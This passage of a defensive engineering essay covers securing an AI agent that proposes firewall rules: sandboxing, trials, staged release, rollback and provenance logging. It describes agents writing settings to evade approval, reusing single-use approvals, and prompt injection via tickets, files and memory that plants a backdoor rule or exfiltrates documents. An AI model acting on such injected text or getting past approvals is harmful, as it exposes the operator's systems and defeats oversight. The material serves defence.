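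OpenAI closed a similar gap in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex protected a project's .codex folder if it existed, but if it didn't, an agent could create it and write settings in it without the usual approval. The fix blocks the path even when the folder doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still describes the folder as protected when it exists, so an administrator should test the installed version.

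The list of protected paths must also include settings that belong to other programs. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* describes how an agent in the editor Cursor could write hooks for Git, the version-control program, which later ran them outside the sandbox. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, Cursor also ran hooks from a Claude Code settings file that an agent could create. Cursor fixed these flaws in versions 2.5 and 3.0.0. Running the agent in a virtual machine doesn't remove the danger. By default, Docker's virtual machine lets the agent change Git hooks in the mounted project folder, and a program on the host may run them later.

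A sandbox should therefore block writes to a protected path whether or not a file exists there. It should also stop the agent from replacing the path's parent folder or reaching the path through a link. An allowlist is safer here too. It should make everything read-only except the firewall agent's folder for proposed rules, and no program should run anything from that folder or read settings there. An engineer can test this by starting with an empty project and having the agent try to create each settings file.

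### A malicious rule leaves by the permitted route

Suppose the company's agent runs in a small virtual machine, has no password for the firewall, and can write only to the proposals folder. The agent then reads the attacker's ticket and puts the "backup vendor" rule in that folder.

The sandbox doesn't stop the agent from writing a rule that lets 203.0.113.7 connect to the database, because writing rules there is the agent's job. If the rule passes the later checks, the firewall applies it outside the sandbox, and 203.0.113.7 can connect without going through the agent. The sandbox does stop the agent from installing rules itself or editing the program that checks them, so the company can be sure that every rule is checked.

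Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The agent's virtual machine blocked most of the internet but had to allow Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain an attacker's access key and instructions for the agent to upload the user's documents to Anthropic. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was approved, and the documents went into the attacker's account.

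Anthropic fixed this by making the proxy accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own access token. That worked because the attacker's requests used a different key. The company can't separate good rules from bad ones this way, since both come from the same agent, through the same folder, with the same credentials. Only their content differs, so the company has to examine it.

### Three ways to try a rule

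A trial tests a rule by running it or by working out what it would do to real traffic, whereas the previous stage checks the rule against invariants by calculation.

| Trial | Faulty block on port 443 | Malicious "backup vendor" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Install it in a copy of the network | A test customer can't open the website | Ordinary tests pass |
| Replay recorded traffic | Every recorded visit to the website changes from allowed to dropped | Nothing changes, unless 203.0.113.7 appears in the recording |
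| Log-only mode on the real firewall | The log fills with visits the rule would have dropped | The log stays empty until 203.0.113.7 tries to connect |

A copy of the network must use the same addresses as the original, or a rule about 10.0.2.20 would match nothing in the copy. The company therefore has to keep the two networks apart. It should also fill the copied database with invented records.

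Testing that outsiders can't reach the database will catch the malicious rule only if the test tries the one address that the rule admits. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a test that tried 1,000 at random would have about one chance in four million of finding it.

The company can do much better by taking the test addresses from the rules. If the rules match only on addresses and ports, the firewall treats every address not covered by a rule the same way. For each destination and port, the company then needs only one attempt from each address or range in the rules, plus one from an address outside them all. These attempts would include one from 203.0.113.7, which would reach the database and expose the rule that allows it.

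A correct invariant would already have rejected that rule. The copy is especially useful because it runs the real firewall software, so it can reveal a mistake in the program that calculates the invariants, or a firewall that handles a rule differently than its manual describes.

Other rules are riskier to try. Testing a new package source means running software from it, so the copy needs its own sandbox. The attacker can also offer clean software during the test and replace it with malicious software afterwards.

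**Replay** compares the old and new rules' verdicts on each connection in a recording of past traffic. Suppose a week's recording contains 400,000 visits to the website and one probe of the database from 203.0.113.7. The malicious rule would change only the probe's verdict, from dropped to allowed. A report that gave only percentages would round that change to zero, so the program should list every newly allowed connection. The recording must include refused connections, or the probe wouldn't appear.

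Replay would show the engineer that the outside machine could have got in, but not what it would have done next, because the recording of a refused connection ends at the refusal.

An attacker can also influence the recording, for example by forging packets that appear to come from the update server. If the recording contained no real update, a rule blocking that server would appear to stop only hostile traffic in the replay.

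**Log-only mode** puts the rule on the real firewall but only records when it matches, while the existing rules still control what gets through. Report-only mode in Microsoft's access policies works the same way. If the attacker tries to reach the database during the trial, the firewall blocks him and the log records the attempt.

An attacker can avoid detection during the trial by waiting for it to end, so the company should vary the trial's length and keep it secret. If the rule's 30-day expiry runs from the date of the proposal, waiting also uses up the time in which the rule could help him. A log-only trial suits rules that open access, because they can usually wait a few days. It suits emergency blocks poorly, because the attack they are meant to stop continues during the trial.

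### Conditions that a trial never meets

All three trials can miss a rule that acts only under certain conditions, even when the rule is an innocent mistake. For example, if a rule wrongly blocks a supplier's server that connects once a month, a week's recording has only about a 23% chance of containing a connection from that server.

A longer recording would catch that mistake, but it doesn't help when the attacker chooses the condition that triggers the rule. The "backup vendor" rule has no effect until he connects from 203.0.113.7, and he chooses when to do that. A rule that opens the database from 1 January will pass any trial that ends before then, and one that opens it only when the main backup server fails will pass unless the server fails during the trial.

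These conditions are easier to find than a backdoor's trigger, which can be anywhere in a model's weights, because a firewall rule states its conditions in its text. A program can list them and build a test for each, for example by setting the copy's clock to 1 January or switching off its backup server. The company can also forbid conditions that it can't test. Its agent proposes rules through a form that has a field for an expiry date but none for a start date, so the agent can't write a rule that takes effect months later.

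Some rules refer to a list of addresses stored elsewhere. A rule that admits "approved vendors" may pass every trial and become harmful a month later, when someone adds 203.0.113.7 to the list. The rule's text and hash stay the same, so the company should run the checks and trials again whenever a list changes.

### What the eBPF verifier guarantees

Some companies filter traffic with eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. A mistake in the kernel can crash the whole machine, so a component called the verifier checks each program before Linux loads it.

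The verifier follows the paths the program could take and tracks what each value could be at each step. It rejects programs that might read or write memory they aren't allowed to use, and programs that it can't show will finish. It also rejects a program if it hasn't finished checking it after analysing a million instructions, so some safe programs are rejected too.

Suppose the company protects its database with an eBPF program that reads the source address and destination port of each packet. In an ordinary packet on a local network, the port ends at the 38th byte. The program must first check that the packet contains at least 38 bytes. Without this check, it might read past the end of the packet, so the verifier would reject the program.

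The correct program lets a packet through to the database only if its source is 10.0.1.10. A malicious version also lets through packets from 203.0.113.7. The verifier accepts both programs because the malicious one reads the same bytes, makes one more comparison and finishes just as reliably. The verifier would also accept a program that dropped all traffic to port 443, since dropping packets is normal for a filter.

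The verifier therefore guarantees that the program is memory-safe and terminates, but not that it enforces the right policy. The verifier in *PACE* instead checks requirements about the network. An administrator who sees that a rule is "verified" should ask which kind of check it passed.

Even the guarantee of memory safety depends on the verifier having no bugs. In 2020, security researchers found that the verifier miscalculated the possible range of some numbers, which could let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine. The agent should therefore not be allowed to load eBPF programs. It can fill in the same form as before, and the trusted compiler can write the program.

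## Releasing rules in stages, rolling them back and investigating

A harmful rule can pass every check and trial, so the company should release new rules in a way that limits how far a bad one spreads and how long it lasts. It also needs to be able to withdraw a bad rule quickly and then trace its source.

### Versions, expiry dates and a limit on changes

A release program, separate from the agent, holds the firewall's credentials and installs the rules. Before each change it saves the complete configuration as a numbered version, with a hash, in a place the agent can't write to. Without these copies, an engineer undoing a change would have to work out what the old rules were.

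The agent's form already puts an expiry date, at most 30 days away, on every rule that opens access. The company's agent proposes about 200 such rules a year, so without expiry the firewall would hold 1,000 of them after five years, many for contractors who left long ago. With expiry and no renewals, about 16 are live at any time. A renewal should go through the same checks and approval as a new rule, because an agent that could renew its own rules could keep the "backup vendor" rule in force indefinitely. The rule for the website's permanent connection to the database also needs a date, but that date should prompt a review, because automatic expiry could take the website down if someone forgot to renew the rule.

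The release program also limits how many changes the agent can make in an hour. The agent normally writes five or six rules a day, so a limit of ten an hour would rarely get in its way. If an attacker gained control at midnight and the engineers arrived at eight, the engineers would have at most 80 rules to examine. With a single limit, however, an attacker could use up the allowance with pointless blocks just before an attack, which would delay the useful ones. Separate limits for each type of rule avoid this, for example two new grants of access an hour and a much larger number of temporary blocks, but no hourly limit stops an attacker who needs only one rule.

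### Automatic return unless someone confirms

Network engineers have long had a safeguard against changes that lock them out of their own equipment. On Juniper routers and firewalls, the command "commit confirmed" temporarily applies a new configuration, and the device returns to the previous one unless someone confirms the change in time. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes the same function for programs that manage devices and gives the default deadline as 600 seconds.

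This would help if a false ticket persuaded the agent to block the administrators' subnet. The administrators couldn't log in to confirm the change, so the firewall would remove the block after ten minutes.

The "backup vendor" rule locks nobody out, so an administrator who confirms any change that leaves the network working would confirm this one too. The person or program confirming a change should therefore read the live rules back from the firewall and compare the access they allow with the access someone approved. Juniper's management platform can automate this step. A program verifies the change on the device, and the device rolls it back if the verification fails or returns no result in time.

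The agent must not take part in the confirmation. A program connected to the device can postpone the deadline indefinitely by repeating its request, and it can set a deadline of up to 4,294,967,295 seconds, or about 136 years. A program with access to the device's ephemeral configuration database, a separate store where confirmed commits don't work, could avoid the safeguard entirely.

A rejected configuration can still be restored easily. In *junos config commit question*, the network engineer DeLong (2022) pointed out that the device records both the temporary change and the automatic return as full commits, so the command "rollback 1" restores the rejected configuration. This helps someone who merely forgot to confirm a change, but one hurried command could also reinstall a malicious rule. The release program should keep its own list of rejected versions and refuse to install them.

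### What a canary release saves

A canary release applies a change to a small part of a system first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. The company in the example has a single firewall, so it can't do this by machine. But suppose it grows to 10,000 hosts (individual computers), each with its own firewall and the same rules. Engineers can measure the damage from a bad rule in host-minutes, the number of affected hosts multiplied by the time the rule is in force:

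exposure = hosts × (minutes to detect + minutes to revert)

Assume that the company takes 30 minutes to detect a problem and 5 to revert the change.

| Release | Calculation | Host-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| To every host at once | 10,000 × 35 | 350,000 |
| To 1% of hosts, with a wait of more than 35 minutes | 100 × 35 | 3,500 |
| To 1% of hosts, then to all after 20 minutes | 100 × 20 + 10,000 × 15 | 152,000 |
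| To 1% of hosts, then to all, with a rule that stays quiet until then | 10,000 × 35 | 350,000 |

The canary cuts exposure by 99% only if the company waits long enough to notice the problem before extending the release. If the company extends it after 20 minutes, nearly half of the benefit is lost.

Releasing rules in stages does not help against a rule like "backup vendor", which has no visible effect until the attacker uses it. The company would notice the faulty block on port 443, because customers could not reach any website in the canary group and traffic would fall. The "backup vendor" rule affects only the database, and if the company picks 100 hosts at random for the canary group, there is a 99% chance that the database is not among them. Even if it is, the attacker can wait a week before connecting.

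The 30-minute assumption also fails for this rule because no customer complains. If nobody notices for three days, the formula gives 43 million host-minutes, but that total is misleading because only one of those hosts matters to the attacker. A canary is therefore poor protection against a patient attacker, even though it works well against faulty rules.

An alert on first use works better against this attacker. The firewall logs the first connection that each new rule admits, and a program sends the log entry to an engineer, whether the connection comes ten minutes or three weeks after the release. The attacker still gets in, but the company learns of it within minutes.

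### Two rule files that went everywhere at once

Two large outages show how fast automatically distributed rule files can spread. Neither was an attack, and no language model wrote either file.

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers and frequently receives files of detection rules. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released one such file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Windows machines that received the file crashed.

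CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it treated the rule files as configuration data and sent them out without these stages.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why testing missed the fault. The rules had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and in four earlier releases, the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules in July specified a value for that field. The program read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The software that validated the file had approved it because it was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

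The mismatch had gone unnoticed for more than four months, although nobody had tried to hide it. A canary release would probably have revealed it, because machines crashed the next time Windows sent the program the relevant kind of notification. Withdrawing the file protected only machines that had not yet received it. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, which was within the normal weekly variation.

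Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, used a file describing the features that a machine-learning system uses to recognise automated visitors. A database query regenerated the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new copy to its whole network. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to the database's permissions on 18 November 2025 made the query return duplicate entries. The file doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handles traffic, causing that software to fail.

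Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, but it did not release the resulting file in stages. Every five minutes the query ran on either an updated or an unchanged part of the database, so the network received a mix of good and bad files and kept recovering and failing again. The engineers at first suspected an attack, all the more so because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to fail too. The lesson for the company is to release whatever reaches the firewalls in stages, even if it has already staged the change that produced it.

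The outage also shows that "minutes to detect" has to include the time spent working out the cause. An automated test flagged the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors, but a correct file did not go out until 14:30, mostly because it took so long to find the cause. With 10,000 hosts, the 182 minutes between the first errors and the correct file would amount to 1.82 million host-minutes.

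By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the network's health and reverts bad changes automatically. If a program can't read a new file, it now keeps the last good one where possible. Cloudflare has also created backup routes to 18 key services, because its engineers rely on its own products to repair the network. The company likewise needs a way to restore its firewall with the agent switched off.

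Staged release delays urgent changes. Cloudflare needs to update its file often and quickly because attackers change their tactics, and an emergency block is just as urgent. The company could give emergency blocks a canary period of a few minutes and ordinary grants one of a few days. New safety systems can also fail. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February to a change meant to replace a risky manual process with an automated one.

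### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring an earlier configuration stops the bad rule from admitting new connections, but the attacker keeps whatever they gained while it was live. Copying a 5-gigabyte database over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about seven minutes, so an attacker who starts at once could finish well within the 35 minutes in the exposure calculation.

| What happened while the rule was live | What rollback does | What the company still has to do |
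|---|---|---|
| The attacker copied customers' records | Nothing | Treat the records as disclosed and tell the people affected |
| He found passwords or access keys in the database | Nothing | Replace them all, wherever they work |
| He created a database account for himself | Closes his route to it, but leaves the account | List all accounts created in that period and delete the unexplained ones |
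| He left a connection open | Nothing, on firewalls that check only new connections | End the connection explicitly |

The new account remains dangerous after the firewall blocks 203.0.113.7, because the web server can still reach the database. An attacker who later finds a flaw in the website could use the account from the web server.

### Going back far enough

The obvious version to restore is the last one before anything went wrong, but the attack may have begun much earlier. Suppose the company has not yet adopted the form or the requirement about the database, and events unfold like this:

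| Date | Event | Live version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent reads the attacker's ticket and notes that 203.0.113.7 belongs to the backup vendor | 330 |
| 4 March | The "backup vendor" rule goes live | 341 |
| 20 March | The attacker connects and copies the database | 429 |
| 23 March | An engineer notices the connection | 445 |

Restoring version 428, the last one before the visible harm, would put the malicious rule back. Version 340 doesn't contain that rule, but it includes ten changes the agent made after reading the ticket, which may have influenced them. Version 330 is the latest one the ticket can't have affected. PACE requires that an earlier verified state exist, but this doesn't help in choosing a version, because the malicious rule passes all of PACE's checks.

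Rolling back to version 330 undoes 115 changes, most of them legitimate. The engineer should delete the malicious rule at once, then rebuild the configuration from version 330 and reapply the later changes that pass the current checks. If nine-tenths of the 115 changes were temporary blocks that have since expired, only about 12 remain to be dealt with, which would take two hours at ten minutes each.

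A record of which steps depended on which can shorten the list further. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems, keeps this record as a graph. When a step fails, for example because of a timeout or invalid data, the protocol rolls back or replans only the steps that relied on it. A malicious rule causes neither, so an engineer would have to mark the ticket as bad before the graph could help.

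### Clearing the agent's memory and the poisoned input

Cloudflare had to stop generating the bad file before it installed a good one, because the next run could have overwritten the good file. Similarly, if the attacker's ticket is still in the queue, or the note about the backup vendor is still in memory, the company's agent may write the rule again an hour after the rollback. The engineer should move the ticket to a store the agent can't read, keeping it as evidence, and remove every note that came from it.

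Such notes are hard to recognise if the agent has merged or rewritten them. Shah and Kathrotia report that, in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the memory system kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source had placed on it. For example, a note that begins as "a customer's ticket gives 203.0.113.7 as our backup vendor" might end as "our backup vendor is 203.0.113.7". Storing each note with a label that recorded its authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that this loss of limits had caused.

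The server that runs the model can also retain the attacker's text, because it keeps a cache of intermediate results (the KV cache) to avoid processing the same text again. According to Shah and Kathrotia's summary of *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), Zhang and Yang tested seven families of open-weight models after an agent had abandoned a course of action. The discarded text was no longer in the request, but the retained cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache corrected all 25. The problem occurs only if a session keeps its cache after the agent abandons the action, so starting a new session without the old server state avoids it. A company that rents its model usually can't inspect the cache.

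An agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash may also get a new single-use token for an action that a person approved only once, and repeat the action. After a rollback, the agent could therefore use the original approval to reinstall the "backup vendor" rule without anyone approving it again. The release program should count how often it has used each approval, keep the count where a rollback can't reset it, and cancel the approvals behind any rule it withdraws.

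### Rollback as a way in

An attacker may want the company to restore an old version. Suppose version 300 let a contractor's machine log in to the reporting server, and version 310 removed that access because someone had broken into the machine. The intruder could cause a visible fault and hope that a hurried engineer restores version 300, which would let the machine log in again. The false diagnoses that persuaded operations agents to downgrade software also exploited the habit of responding to a fault by restoring an older version.

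Keeping the last good file when a new one is unreadable carries a similar risk. An attacker who can corrupt each update on its way to the firewall can keep the old rules in force and block the correction. The firewall should therefore raise an alarm when its rules have gone too long without an update.

To prevent harmful rollbacks, the company can keep a list of security fixes that the release program reapplies to any version it restores. The company should also run its current checks on the old version before installing it, since that version may have passed only weaker ones. Restoring a version that predates a recent security fix should require a second person's approval, even in an emergency.

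### Systems that let agents undo their actions

Researchers have tried to build undo into agents, at first mainly to correct mistakes. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check a proposed one. The system it describes lets a model act first and then lets the user reverse the action. For actions that can't be reversed, such as an email sent some time ago, the system limits the damage by restricting what the model can access.

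GoEX can undo a database change by holding the transaction open until the user accepts it, and a file change by restoring an earlier version. For other services, it may prompt the model to write the reverse action. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this action is not guaranteed to work, and let developers supply tested reversals instead. A model that wrote a malicious rule could also write an undo command that leaves the rule in place, so the company should undo rule changes only by restoring stored versions. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements.

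Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, made the decision to undo automatic. STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems. Before a repair, it records the state of the system and calculates a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

A is the set of active alerts, V the set of broken service agreements and L the set of unhealthy machines, and the weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each counts. One agent then carries out at most 20 commands. STRATUS keeps the changes unless the score has risen, in which case an undo agent reverses them, starting with the last. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

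The researchers prove that a repair never leaves the score higher than it was before, if only one agent changes the system at a time and undo restores the earlier state exactly. They concede that exact undo is difficult in practice, especially when an action affects an outside system.

Undo made a large difference on 13 repair problems, with GPT-4o as the model:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved |
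|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) |
| Retries without undo | 3 (23.1%) |
| Retries with undo | 9 (69.2%) |

Failed repairs had often made the system harder to fix, so new attempts helped little until the agent could return to the starting point. The sample is small, and a second benchmark gives weaker support. STRATUS solved half of that benchmark's 18 problems, but in eight it benefited from simulated faults that disappeared after a restart. Real faults, such as a wrong setting, would often remain.

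The faulty block on port 443 sets off alerts, raises the score and triggers an undo. The malicious "backup vendor" rule causes no alert, breaks no service agreement and harms no machine, so the score stays the same and STRATUS keeps the rule. The company could add a large penalty for each broken invariant, but it would also have to check the invariants during the repair, because a rule that opened the database for ten minutes and then closed it would leave the final score unchanged.

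*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, recommends making agents' actions reversible and cites only STRATUS as support. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) relies less on agents, letting them propose repairs only as combinations of seven permitted operations. A small trusted program checks each proposal before anything runs.

A different approach delays anything irreversible. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat an agent's whole task as one transaction. Changes to files go into a shadow copy, and messages and other outside effects wait in an outbox. The system records which results came from which sources, checks the task as a whole, and then either releases everything or discards it. The condition for release is

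commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

The task T may take effect only if it satisfies the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force at that time (Cₜ), its external effects E are still pending, and its file writes W and deletions D can still be reversed.

This suits firewall rules, because a chain of harmless-looking steps can lead from a stranger's text to a live configuration. An unprotected agent broke policy in all 45 risky workflows. Existing defences, as adapted by the researchers, stopped 14 of the violations in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Because the researchers built the adaptations themselves, the comparison is weak evidence of how any particular product would have done. Rolling back took a median of 4.17 milliseconds.

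Cordon can't recall an effect, such as a live firewall rule, after releasing it. It also judges one task at a time. The two rules that together open a path through the reporting server came from separate tickets, so each could pass as its own transaction. The company would still need to check the complete configuration.

Other work restores the agent as well as its environment. According to Shah and Kathrotia, *Crab* (2026) saves the state of the sandbox after steps that change files or programs, and restores it correctly where rewinding the conversation alone fails. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent and its environment to matching checkpoints, then lets the agent continue with information from the failed attempt. This is useful after an accidental error, but after an injection that information could include the attacker's text.

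### What to record for each rule

An investigator who starts from a bad rule needs to trace it back to its source. For the "backup vendor" rule, the record should contain:

| Item | What to store | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The identity, author, time and hash of each ticket, log entry, note and instruction file | Where the address came from |
| Model | The exact version and settings, and the provider or relay that supplied the reply | Whether a replay uses the same model |
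| Checks | Each check's version, its result and any rejected drafts | Whether a check failed or didn't cover the harm |
| Approver | The person, the exact rule on the screen and the number of times the approval was used | Whether someone approved this rule, and only once |
| Release | The versions before and after, the expiry date and the first connection admitted | How long the attacker had access |

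Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend recording much of this information about inputs, including where each retrieved document came from and whether it changed unexpectedly. They also suggest checking the format of tool outputs, because a long sentence in a field that should contain "yes" or "no" may be an injected instruction. Their list of threats includes tampering with telemetry, so the company can't assume its logs are accurate. This is a position paper and doesn't test the recommendations.

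Ordinary code around the model should write the record, since the model may misreport what it read. Each entry should include the previous entry's hash, so that changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. Shah and Kathrotia propose adding an entry whenever information moves between the agent's prompt, history, memory and surroundings, including when the agent shortens its history or restores an earlier state.

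They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of which had a planted fault. The six kinds of fault included hostile text in the input, a reused approval and an incomplete rollback.

| Records available | Faults detected | Traced to the right step | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| A standard tracing format | 23.3% | 10.8% | 35.0% |
| The full record | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0% |
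| The full record without the links between sources and results | Not reported | 48.3% | Not reported |

The researchers designed both the faults and the records, so real investigations will probably succeed less often. Still, the large drop without the links shows that a list of the agent's actions is much less useful if nobody can tell which input led to which action.

The records take up little space. An entry averaged 524 bytes and typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write. If each of the company's 2,000 rules produced 50 entries a year, the year's records would fill about 52 megabytes, plus the stored tickets and logs. However, the method depends on the code that writes the records being sound, and an attacker may still flood the system with events or lead the agent to act through a channel that nobody logs.

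### Telling a faulty rule from a compromised one

The investigation can begin with the address. If 203.0.113.7 appears in a customer's ticket, the ticket is the likely cause. An engineer can test this by giving the same model version the same inputs in a sandbox, 20 times with the ticket and 20 times without. If the agent writes the rule 18 times with the ticket and never without it, the ticket almost certainly caused the rule. To determine whether the sender meant harm, the company still has to find out who the sender is and who controls the address.

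| What the record shows | Likely cause | What to suspend |
|---|---|---|
| An approved vendor's address was correct in the input, and the model changed a digit | Faulty output | The rule |
| The address came from a customer's ticket | Prompt injection, or a misunderstanding | The rule, the ticket, and all grants based on customers' tickets |
| The address came from a note or an instruction file | An earlier injection, or altered settings | The agent, until someone has cleaned its memory and settings |
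| The address appears in none of the inputs | An invented address, an altered reply, a hardware fault or a backdoor | The model and the connection that supplied it |
| Entries are missing, or the chain of hashes is broken | Unknown | The agent and everything it can change |

A rule can also be faulty because the agent lost an instruction. Long-running agents condense their history to save space, and in one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the condensed versions kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If an engineer told the agent never to open the database and that instruction was missing when it wrote the rule, an accident becomes a more likely explanation. But an attacker can cause the same loss by sending a very long ticket that makes the agent condense its history early.

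An attacker can also make a malicious rule look like a typing error. If the real vendor uses 203.0.113.17, a rule that admits an attacker at 203.0.113.7 could appear to be missing a digit. The company should treat any unexplained rule that admits an outsider as compromised until it knows who controls the address. It should withdraw the rule before investigating, because Cloudflare's engineers needed hours to find the cause of their outage even with no attacker trying to mislead them.

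### When to suspend the model

Deleting the rule is enough if the record shows that it was an isolated mistake. The company should also suspend the model if no input accounts for the rule, if the same unexplained address appears in rules for unrelated tickets, or if replays with clean inputs reproduce the rule. The suspension should cover every agent that uses the same weights or the same relay. The model may be compromised even if the replays don't reproduce the rule. A model that writes such a rule about 15% of the time could still produce none in 20 replays, and the replays may not include a backdoor's trigger.

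To find out which component is at fault, the engineer can send the stored inputs to the provider without going through the relay. If the rule no longer appears, the relay is the most likely cause, although chance or a temporary hardware fault could also explain the difference. If the rule still appears, the engineer can run the same inputs on a different developer's model to see whether only the original model produces it.

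Engineers would have to write the rules by hand during the suspension. At five or six rules a day and ten minutes each, this would take about an hour a day, which the company can keep up for several weeks. A company that depends on automatic blocking could let a different model with no authority to open access propose temporary blocks in the meantime.

The model's earlier rules also need to be reviewed. If it has been in service for three months, it has written about 500 rules, of which about 50 opened access. An engineer could review those 50 in about eight hours, starting with any that are still live.
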